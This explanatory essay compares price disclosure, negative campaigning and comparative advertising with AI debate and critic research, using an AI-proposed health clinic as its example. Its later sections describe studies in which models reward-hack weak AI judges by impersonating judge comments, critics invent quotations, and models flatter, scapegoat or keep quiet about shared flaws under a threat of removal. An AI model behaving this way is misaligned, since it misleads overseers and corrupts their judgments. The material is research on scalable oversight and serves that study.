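In August 2015, StubHub tested whether to go back to showing its fee only at checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2021) analysed the experiment in *Price Salience and Product Choice*. It covered several million visitors, half of whom continued to see full prices. The other half, who saw the fee only at checkout, spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to buy at least once. Those who bought also chose more expensive tickets, often closer to the stage.

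Many people backed out when the fee appeared. At the last step, 19% of the late-fee group went through with the purchase, compared with 33% of the group that had seen the full price all along. But the late-fee group had been much more likely to pick out a ticket, so StubHub still sold more.

Experience with the site helped only a little, as showing fees late still raised spending by 15% among people who had visited at least ten times. These visitors may differ from newcomers in other ways, but Blake and colleagues suggest that people can expect a fee and still find it hard to allow for it when they compare tickets. After the experiment, StubHub switched to showing fees late across the whole site.

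The experiment is strong evidence that hiding a fee increased sales on one large site. It is weaker evidence about competition between sellers, because it compared visitors to the same site and didn't follow the ones who left. The fee was also unavoidable, unlike the hotel's extras. StubHub announced that its own prices were complete, but this didn't show visitors what another site would add later.

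Hiding a charge doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues describe a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started to buy tickets, but more of them gave up, and the two effects cancelled out. But Brunner and Zihlmann (2023), in *Drip Pricing and After-sales with Behavioral Consumers*, cite two experiments in laboratory markets in which buyers did worse when sellers revealed charges one step at a time.

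### Making every seller show the full price

A seller that starts showing its full price before its competitors do looks expensive beside them, but a rule can make all sellers switch at once. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) introduced such a rule on May 12, 2025. Any business, including a third-party platform, that advertises a price for live-event tickets or short-term lodging must clearly show the total, including mandatory fees. The FTC's original proposal covered many other businesses, such as restaurants, food delivery services and car rental companies, according to Foley & Lardner's *Is Your Company Prepared for the FTC’s Junk Fees Rule* (2025).

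The rule deals directly with fees like StubHub's. It does much less about the extras in the hotel example, because guests can decline them and the hotel can leave them out of the total.

Forcing sellers to disclose quality can also disadvantage buyers. Ispano and Schwardmann's *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (2016) models a market in which some buyers aren't suspicious enough when sellers stay silent about quality. In this model, mandatory disclosure makes the market more efficient but shifts some of the gains from buyers to firms.

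### Flaws that every plan shares

The health office could have the same problem with its three clinic plans. Suppose all three understate running costs by $400,000 a year because they assume nurses will accept less than the local hospital pays. The models that wrote the plans have the wage figures, but the official hasn't thought to ask for them.

If model A points this out, the official learns that plan A has the flaw too, so A gains no advantage over B and C. She may also decide that the town can't afford a clinic. If each plan started with a one-in-three chance of winning and the news makes her cancel the project 40% of the time, A's chance falls from 33% to 20%. Model A would do no better by quietly correcting its own plan, which would then look $400,000 a year more expensive than the others.

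A proposer that wants to win therefore has a reason to stay silent about a flaw that its own plan shares. This reason disappears if A can fix the flaw and its rivals can't. A could expose the wage problem and offer a design that needs fewer nurses, much as the fourth seller of repair plans exposes the charges and undercuts the others. A also gains by exposing a shared error if its own is smaller, as long as the official applies the criticism to every plan and still wants a clinic. A proposer that expects to lose risks little by speaking up. A flaw that only a rival has, such as plan B's untested roof, is much easier to attack.

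As with the omissions described earlier, proposers could learn to keep quiet about this from training on the official's choices, without understanding why. Adding more copies of the same model may not help, because none of them is likely to have a better design. A critic with no plan in the contest doesn't have this reason to keep quiet, provided someone rewards it for finding real flaws.

The official could also ask every proposer to state the wage it assumes for nurses and the source of that figure. She would then notice a blank and could treat it as bad news, as the buyer does in Milgrom's model. But she would have to know to ask about nurses' pay.

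## Attacks on rivals in elections, advertising and AI debates

All three clinic plans share the low wage assumption, but the untested supermarket roof is a problem only for plan B. If model A persuades the official that the roof is too weak, A becomes more likely to win without improving its own plan.

How much this helps the official depends on when A would make the claim. Suppose roofs like this one are too weak 30% of the time. If A warns her only when the drawings show a real problem, she can conclude from a warning that the roof is too weak. If A also warns her about half of the sound roofs, a warning raises the chance of a weak roof from 30% to only 46%. If A warns her every time, she learns nothing about this roof, though the attack might still prompt her to order a survey she would otherwise have skipped.

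### When lowering a rival pays

Candidates for office face a similar choice. *Modeling Negative Campaigning* (Skaperdas and Grofman, 1995) models candidates who divide their resources between promoting themselves and attacking opponents. An attack reduces support for both the target and the attacker, because some voters dislike attacks. According to *Are candidates rational when it comes to negative campaigning* (2022), each candidate in the model tries to maximise the gap between their own expected support and their opponent's. An attack can therefore help the attacker even if both candidates lose support, as long as the target loses more.

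The model predicts that the front-runner in a two-candidate race will attack less than the opponent. One explanation is that an attack can turn away more voters when its target has more supporters. If it turns away one supporter in ten, a candidate with 60% of the vote loses 6 points, while a candidate with 40% loses only 4. The same reasoning fits the model's prediction that nobody in a three-candidate race will attack the weaker of two opponents. In the model, a candidate far behind both others won't attack at all, perhaps because most of the votes the target lost would go to the other strong candidate.

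How much an attack helps also depends on the number of rivals. Suppose every plan starts with a score of 10, and its chance of winning is its score divided by the total. A proposer can either add 2 points to its own score or take 2 points from one rival. In the last column, the official dislikes attacks and also takes 1 point from the attacker.

| Number of plans | Chance at the start | After adding 2 points to its own score | After taking 2 points from one rival | After the same attack, if it costs the attacker 1 point |
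|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 54.5% | 55.6% | 52.9% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 37.5% | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 11.8% | 10.2% | 9.3% |

With two plans, the attacker gains whatever the target loses. With three, the bystander gains as much as the attacker without doing anything. If the attacker loses a point for attacking, its chance of approval doesn't change, while the bystander's rises to 37%. With ten plans, attacking one rival barely helps the attacker, even if the official doesn't mind the attack.

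Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, looked for this pattern in American primaries for the House, the Senate and state governorships. American general elections nearly always have two main candidates, but a primary, in which a party picks its candidate, can have many. Advertisements in two-candidate primaries were more than twice as likely to be negative as those in larger fields, and negativity kept falling as the number of candidates rose. The result held when the researchers adjusted for features of the races, candidates and advertisements, but they couldn't assign the number of candidates at random, so two-candidate races may also be more bitter for other reasons.

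If the health office wants fewer attacks, this is a reason to invite three or more proposers rather than two. But a larger field also weakens the incentive to point out real flaws, so the office may not want fewer attacks. If studying plan B's roof takes model A some effort, and C gets half the benefit, A may not do it.

### Experiments with three-way races

Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, tested the effect on bystanders in a real election. In 2015, the mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people in southern Italy, faced two main challengers. One of them, Armando Lamberti, let the researchers direct his door-to-door volunteers. In 18 randomly chosen precincts, the volunteers gave a positive message, promising more dialogue and better local services. In another 18, they criticised the mayor for old politics, waste and high taxes.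 They did not visit the remaining 19.

The other challenger, who had taken no part in this, had a vote share 3.7 percentage points higher in the precincts with the negative message than in those with the positive one. The mayor's share was 0.4 points lower and Lamberti's was 0.8 points lower, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

The bystander's gain fits the theory, but the losses fit it less well. On these estimates, the mayor and Lamberti together lost only 1.2 points, so about two-thirds of the bystander's gain must have come from minor candidates. With 36 precincts, this could be noise. Lamberti also finished a distant third, so voters who turned against the mayor may have picked the bystander mainly because that challenger had a better chance of winning, rather than because they disliked attacks.

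Galasso and colleagues then ran a survey that removed these complications. Nearly 3,000 Italians imagined they had just moved to a fictional town and watched videos of its candidates for mayor, played by actors. The candidates had similar backgrounds and no party ideology, and in the three-candidate version respondents read that all three had similar chances of winning. One challenger either gave a positive speech or attacked the mayor, in a calm or an aggressive tone.

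| Share of respondents choosing | Positive speech | Calm attack | Aggressive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates: the attacker | 54% | 46% | 32.5% |
| Two candidates: the mayor | 46% | 54% | 67.5% |
| Three candidates: the attacker | 29.4% | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Three candidates: the mayor | 34.7% | 30.0% | 30.7% |
| Three candidates: the bystander | 35.9% | 53.0% | 54.4% |

The bystander's gain is much larger here than in Cava de' Tirreni. More surprisingly, the attack failed even in the two-candidate race, where the attacker should have had the most to gain. Respondents who saw the attack were less likely to think the attacker would make a good mayor and more likely to see him as politically extreme.

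Part of this effect may come from respondents hearing less about what the attacker would do, rather than from the attack itself. The positive speech set out the challenger's proposals for tourism and the local economy, while the attack covered the mayor's mistakes on the same issues. A proposer with a sixty-page plan has room to describe its own clinic and add a page criticizing plan B's roof. The effect of tone is easier to isolate, because the calm and aggressive videos used the same script. In the two-candidate race, the attacker lost about another 13 points by shouting and pounding the table.

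### Whether attacks win votes

A much larger body of research also gives little support to the idea that attacks usually work. *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns*, a 2007 meta-analysis by Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, combined 111 studies of real and simulated campaigns. Of 43 findings about votes or voting intentions, only 12 favoured the attacker, and most of the effects were close to zero.

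Attacks tended to make people like the target less (22 of 31 findings), but they also tended to make people like the attacker less (33 of 40). After Lau and colleagues adjusted for sample size and measurement error, liking fell by an average of 0.14 standard deviations for the target and 0.21 for the attacker. These averages come from partly different sets of studies, so they don't prove that attacks usually reduce liking for the attacker more than for the target.

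Studies of real campaigns could underestimate the benefit of attacking. If trailing candidates attack more, as Skaperdas and Grofman predict, attackers will often lose because they were already behind. Experiments avoid this problem, but in this literature they produced the largest effects in both directions. An average effect near zero can also hide large differences between attacks, since a well-aimed one might work and a clumsy one might backfire. Lau and colleagues looked for conditions that would distinguish attacks that work from those that backfire, such as whether the attacker was a challenger or an incumbent, and found nothing consistent.

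People exposed to negative campaigns also knew slightly more about the campaign. Eleven of 15 findings showed this, but the average gain was less than a tenth of a standard deviation. So voters may learn a little from attacks, though knowing more about a campaign doesn't necessarily tell them which candidate would govern better. Negative campaigning also slightly reduced trust in government. An official who reads three plans whose proposers accuse one another of incompetence might also come to trust all of them less, and could decide not to build a clinic.

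An attacker can sometimes avoid the backlash by having someone else make the attack. Galasso and colleagues point out that American candidates have increasingly left attacks to outside groups since 2010, when a Supreme Court ruling lifted limits on those groups' advertising, and that such attacks seem to cause less backlash. The health office could have the same problem if the vendor behind plan A also supplied one of the supposedly neutral critics.

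### Naming a competitor in an advertisement

Companies that attack a competitor's product face legal limits that politicians mostly don't. American and European rules both allow comparative advertising, which names or clearly identifies a competitor, but they restrict it differently.

In a 1979 policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission encouraged advertisers to name competitors, reasoning that truthful comparisons help people choose, encourage better products and can lower prices. A company may disparage a rival's product if its claims are true and not deceptive. The commission also told industry bodies not to demand stronger proof for claims about a competitor than for a company's claims about itself. Some industry codes had banned "disparagement" altogether, which could have protected bad products from accurate criticism.

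The European Union's *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006) sets more conditions on comparative advertising. A comparison must not mislead or discredit or denigrate a competitor. It must cover products that meet the same need and objectively compare features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". Courts can require the advertiser to produce evidence quickly and can treat a factual claim as false if the evidence is missing or too weak.

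Either set of rules would allow plan A's proposer to say that plan B includes no roof survey, if that is true. Calling plan B a reckless gamble would be much harder to defend under the European rules, because nobody can verify that claim. The requirement to produce evidence seems especially useful for AI proposers. The official could insist that every criticism of a rival cite a page of the rival's plan or a source she can open, and ignore any that don't. This wouldn't stop a proposer from picking out a trivial flaw, which is presumably why the directive also requires the features compared to be material and representative.

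In *Push-Me Pull-You*, Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015) studied attack advertising among brands of over-the-counter painkillers in the United States, which often attack one another by name. They used data on the content and cost of the industry's television advertising to work out how much each brand spent on targeting each rival. They estimated that an attack hurt the target more than it helped the advertiser. In a 2012 draft of the paper, which covered advertisements from 2001 to 2005, attacks were half as effective as self-promotion at raising a brand's own perceived quality.

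This fits a market with three or more competitors, where the attacker doesn't gain everything the target loses. But the estimates assume that each brand chose its advertising to maximise profit, and they measure buyers' opinions of the brands, which may differ from how well the pills worked. An accurate warning about side effects could do the same damage as an exaggerated one.

### The Hunger Game Debate

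In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how language models behave when only one of them can win. Four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, worked on the same task over several rounds and could read one another's earlier answers. In the ordinary version, they simply discussed the task. In the competitive version, they were told in the prompt that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform".

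The models wrote short persuasive essays, developed research proposals or searched for answers to difficult factual questions. Another language model rated their contributions from 0 to 4 on flattery, inflammatory tone, puffery (grand claims that nobody can check) and aggressiveness towards opponents. The over-competition score in the table is the average of these four ratings. To measure factuality, the researchers split each answer into claims and had a model check them against search results. In a third version, a language model acting as a "fair judge" scored the contributions after every round and gave advice.

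| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive prompt | Competitive prompt and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: over-competition, 0–4 | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Essays: factuality, 0–1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Research proposals: over-competition, 0–4 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research proposals: factuality, 0–1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Search questions: over-competition, 0–4 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
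| Search questions: share correct | 24% | 20% | 10% |

The competitive prompt changed behaviour much less when the question had a definite answer. A model that has found the right name or date can point to it, so it has less to gain from sounding impressive than a model defending an essay.

Most of the rise in the essay score came from puffery and inflammatory language. Aggressiveness rose from 0.14 to 1.17, a little over a quarter of the total increase. These ratings don't show whether the attacks misled anyone. The instructions for rating aggressiveness covered both insults and language that presents an opponent's ideas as "incomplete or inferior", and the rater didn't check whether that description was accurate. A model could have raised its aggressiveness score by correctly pointing out that an opponent had left out a roof survey.

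One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to separate attacks from legitimate criticism. In a debate about surveillance, a model called its rivals' proposals "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric". But it also objected in the same passage that a proposed tax relied on companies not moving abroad, a reasonable point that a judge might want to hear. Deleting the passage for its tone would also remove that objection.

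The fair judge reduced every over-competition score and made the essays and proposals more factual, though still less factual than in the ordinary debate. But on the search questions, the share of correct answers halved, and it fell just as low in a version with ten models. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the models converge too early and discouraged the guesses that hard searches need.

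The judge's instructions suggest another possible explanation. On the search task, the judge scored how accurate an answer seemed and how much confidence it showed, without having the correct answer for comparison. Although the judge had no favourites, scoring answers this way could push models towards sounding certain, much as clients do with human advisers.

In another variation, the judge did have a favourite and praised that model whatever it wrote. The models attacked one another less than they did with no judge, but several became much more flattering. We would expect this if the models respond to whatever seems likely to win. It also shows that fewer attacks don't necessarily mean better proposals.

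These results show how models responded to a prompt. Nobody trained the models on the debates' outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show a learned incentive to attack. Whether training can teach a model to make spurious criticisms is a separate question. The models may partly have been acting out the kind of contest the prompt described. The prompt also introduced rivalry and the threat of removal together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A health office that asked for three plans and said it would choose one might see a much smaller effect.

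### Competitors who judge one another

Attacking a rival is more tempting when the attacker also helps choose the winner. Researchers are often in this position because the experts best able to review a paper or grant proposal may be competing with its authors.

In *Peer Review and Competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (2016), Stefano Balietti, Robert Goldstone and Dirk Helbing had 144 participants design pictures on a computer, submit them to one of three exhibitions and score one another's submissions. A picture went on display if its average score was high enough. In one version, every displayed picture earned its maker the same amount. In the competitive version, the makers of the pictures in an exhibition shared a fixed prize, so reviewers could earn more by giving other people's pictures low scores.

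Competition led people to make more varied and innovative pictures, but it also led to more unfair reviews, less agreement among reviewers and more rejections. The researchers also collected 23,627 ratings from people online who had no stake in the game. By these ratings, competition didn't make the pictures significantly more creative. Rejecting more pictures didn't raise the average quality of those displayed either, because the reviewers also rejected more of the good ones.

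Ma and colleagues tried something similar with their four models. After each round, the models voted for the worst proposal, and the model whose proposal got the most votes had to leave. On the essays, this lowered the over-competition score to 0.70, almost exactly as much as the fair judge did. The votes didn't look arbitrary, since o3 won 57% of the essay debates and Gemini 31%, and the models' order of survival roughly matched their Chatbot Arena ranking, though that ranking is itself a measure of approval.

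But the voting got more strategic as fewer models remained. The researchers had a language model rate the votes from 0 to 4 for scapegoating, meaning criticizing an opponent to avoid elimination. Between the first and third rounds, the average rose from 0.08 to 0.42 on the essays and from 0.04 to 0.48 on the research proposals. Explicit talk of wanting to win rose even more. These levels are low, but the models had no practice. A proposer trained on whether it survived could learn that the rival with the best plan is the most dangerous one to leave in the contest.

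## AI critics arguing before a weaker AI judge

A critic that hasn't proposed a plan of its own gains nothing by eliminating the strongest one, and it has no reason to keep quiet about a flaw that every plan shares. But if its reward depends on the judge rejecting a plan, false objections earn as much reward as true ones whenever the judge can't tell them apart. Researchers have tested such critics mainly on mathematics and programming problems, where they can compare the judge's verdicts with the right answers.

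### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. Over many debates, training makes the model argue more like the winners. After training, people can use the model's answers without holding a debate.

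"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska debater replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early could have picked the wrong place. The debate should end only when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

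The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." To see how this could be true, suppose plan B's cost table has 1,024 lines and its total is too low. The critic objects, so the proposer has to give a subtotal for each half of the table. At least one subtotal must be wrong, and the critic points to it. The proposer splits that half in two, and they continue. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single line, such as the price of a ventilation fan, which the official can check with a supplier.

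Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. They show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short steps could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems. A judge who checks one model's answer, with no opponent, can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

Another experiment tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 74.4%. If the dishonest debater also had to commit to one false digit at the start, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

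Neither debater could fake a pixel. *AI safety via debate* stresses that debate works only if the evidence shown to the judge can't be faked. Later in 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* asked whether debate's central claim would hold for statements that are hard to check.

To measure what an opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a version that stands in for RLHF, in which the consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Assigning wrong answers this often can make consultancy look worse than it is, because a model may seldom choose them itself. Some newer experiments let the consultant defend its own answer.

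*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters made a model judge more accurate, after earlier attempts had found no significant gain. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own.

### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

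*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a reason for using opposed advocates that applies even when nobody lies. Suppose the health official is choosing between a northern and a southern site, and will wait if the evidence favours neither. Looking for evidence for one site costs $1,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. She can't see how hard anyone looks, so she pays a bonus only if the evidence leads her to pick a site.

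An investigator who finds evidence for both sites leaves her undecided and earns nothing, just like one who finds no evidence at all. This makes it tempting to study only one site. Two advocates don't have this problem if each gets a bonus only when their own site wins. If x is the chance of finding evidence, K is the cost of looking and w is the bonus, the conditions for studying both sites are:

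two advocates: x(1 − x)w ≥ K

one investigator: x(1 − 2x)w ≥ K

With these numbers, each advocate needs a bonus of about $4,760, and the official pays $2,000 on average, which is what the work costs. A lone investigator needs a bonus of about $8,330, and the official pays $3,500 on average. If the chance of finding evidence is 50% or more, no bonus is large enough to make the investigator study both sites.

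The advantage comes from paying for decisions. If the official could pay about $3,330 for each piece of evidence, one investigator would do the job for the same $2,000. But a model trained on a judge's verdicts is like an investigator paid for decisions, so the argument for a separate critic seems to apply.

Finding more evidence doesn't guarantee a better decision, since advocates can choose what to show. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014) finds that advocates work harder to gather evidence than a judge does. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) models a court that compares each side's most favourable evidence and one that averages all the evidence neutrally, and finds that neither is always better.

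### Training a proposer against a critic

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can stop a proposer from learning to fool its judge. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF but takes its reward from an AI judge.

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, was trained to play both the proposer and the critic. The proposer solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic read the solution and wrote an objection. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the proposer's final answer was correct. The judge did not change during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems held back for testing on its own, and the proposer soon overtook it.

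The judge considered each case eight times. The proposer's reward, r, was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts accepted the answer, the proposer got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only for measurement, except in a comparison run that rewarded the proposer for matching them.

| What the proposer's reward depended on | Highest accuracy on new problems |
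|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Whether the answer was correct | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers, a gain of only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

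The difference in the judge's reliability is more important. Reliability was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily during training, and the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak. This matters a lot when there are no known correct answers to check against, because a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

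Without a critic, the proposer learned crude tricks. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this impersonation. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same hacking behaviour.

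### Rivalry without criticism

Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarded only the one it preferred. They hoped the judge would be harder to fool with an incorrect solution if it also saw a correct one. Instead, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

This experiment trained the same model for the same judge with and without a rival, which is close to the comparison missing from the chatbot cases. It was preliminary, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily, but it suggests that competing for approval can speed up reward hacking when nobody points out the competitors' mistakes. A health office may need a critic more if it trains its proposers by choosing among three plans than if it rates each plan separately.

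### Why the critiques had to be short

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour longer text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post of the same title, report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly every answer, right or wrong, the proposer has little incentive to solve the problem correctly.

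The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised the critic for writing more. The critic could still reason privately at greater length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. A drawback of the limits is that a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers think critics will hack the judge unless something restrains them.

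Even the short critiques weren't especially honest. In most runs, the critic had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped or claims it hadn't justified. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but the judge rarely sided with these in a majority of its eight verdicts.

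Rewards also overrode the proposer's instructions. When the researchers told it to give wrong answers, it still reached about the same peak accuracy in training, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a dishonest critic as a failure in itself. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and after training they keep only the proposer's first answer. This makes sense if the critic is only a training tool. But the official choosing a clinic reads the critiques herself, and she could reject plan B because of an invented problem with its roof. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training proposers against a critic than for giving her a critic trained this way.

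When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the critic started inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The judge often accepted these falsehoods. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply, although the replies were also full of bold type, capital letters and accusations.

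Training with the true answers also isn't enough to make a critic persuasive. In a separate test, the researchers used those answers to train critics. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or it may have changed its verdicts too rarely.

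It's less clear whether the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. But Kenton and colleagues cite work by Gould and colleagues that selected the best of many outputs as a substitute for training. There, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic brought little further improvement.

### When accuracy rose but the judge got worse

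Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, using a Qwen model as proposer and critic and a weaker model as judge. The proposer's accuracy on mathematics problems rose, but the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they contained a mistake. In longer debates, it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and attacked in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers.

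A proposer's accuracy can rise even when the judge is often wrong, as long as correct answers win more often than incorrect ones. If the judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, being right triples the proposer's chance of a reward. But the judge still rejects 70% of correct answers, so someone who used its verdicts to choose a plan would do badly.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems that Wells and colleagues used. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, and the judge could already assess them well, so there was little left to learn. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. In their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and trained all of the model's parameters.

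This explanation is plausible, because a critic that can't get much better at finding mistakes may gain more from sounding outraged. But the word limits could matter just as much, since Kenton's critics dominated when they had no word limit. Nobody seems to have varied these conditions one at a time.

### Whether the judge checks what the critic says

Even without any training, a critic doesn't always help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker judges decide whether stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles were correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer over two rounds. Debate added a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

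Each judge's score is its macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column of the table shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves instead of just summarising what the others had said.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic, in points | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
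|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped in the first three pairings, though the Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The differences in the last two pairings could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the other two, they were about equally good, so the judge had little to gain by listening. These judges also did less of their own checking once a critic had argued.

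Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected correct answers about as often as before. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap, so the gain there doesn't seem to come just from more computing power.

The researchers also tried leaving out the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the verdict stayed the same 94–99% of the time. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that a reply helped Kenton's weakened judge. Elasky's critics could agree with an answer and weren't trained to win, so they probably made fewer false accusations for the proposer to rebut.

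Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions also appeared together each time, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more, and both could reflect more capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update, adds mathematics problems and reports that debate helps once the judge passes a certain level of ability. In a health office, adding a critic could make an official less careful if she reads its report instead of opening the plan.

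### Flaws that neither side can find

In the cost table example, the critic always knew which half contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that this is often unrealistic. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. This became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

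One illustration uses a very large number whose prime factors nobody knows. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but finding out which requires information about the factors that neither debater can work out.

Suppose plan B forecasts running costs of $3 million a year from 200 assumptions, all of which have to be right. Similar clinics nearly always cost $4 million, so the critic is confident that the forecast is too low but can't say which assumption is wrong. If there is only one mistake and the official checks ten assumptions at random, she has a 95% chance of missing it. A dishonest critic could make the same complaint about a sound forecast, and she would find nothing wrong then either, so she can hardly tell the two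 debates apart.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing who has to find the error. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

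If the prover has hidden a false claim so well that it can't find the claim itself, it can't reliably point to a bad estimate. Suppose one of q claims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 1/q chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimate will be off by only 1/q and the prover will get little reward. An estimator can use this approach against any dishonest prover, and on average it needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover has.

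An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about each part can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the largest chance that any one part is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority for certain would take a 25% doubt about each favourable study, so ρ is 4. Plan B's forecast fails if any of its 200 assumptions is wrong, so ρ is 200, and a half-percent doubt about each assumption could overturn it.

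The procedure will therefore reject some true claims. The proposer could avoid this with a more robust argument, such as one based on the actual running costs of thirty similar clinics, where a few bad records wouldn't change the conclusion. This seems like a good incentive, because an official should be wary of a forecast that depends on 200 guesses all being right.

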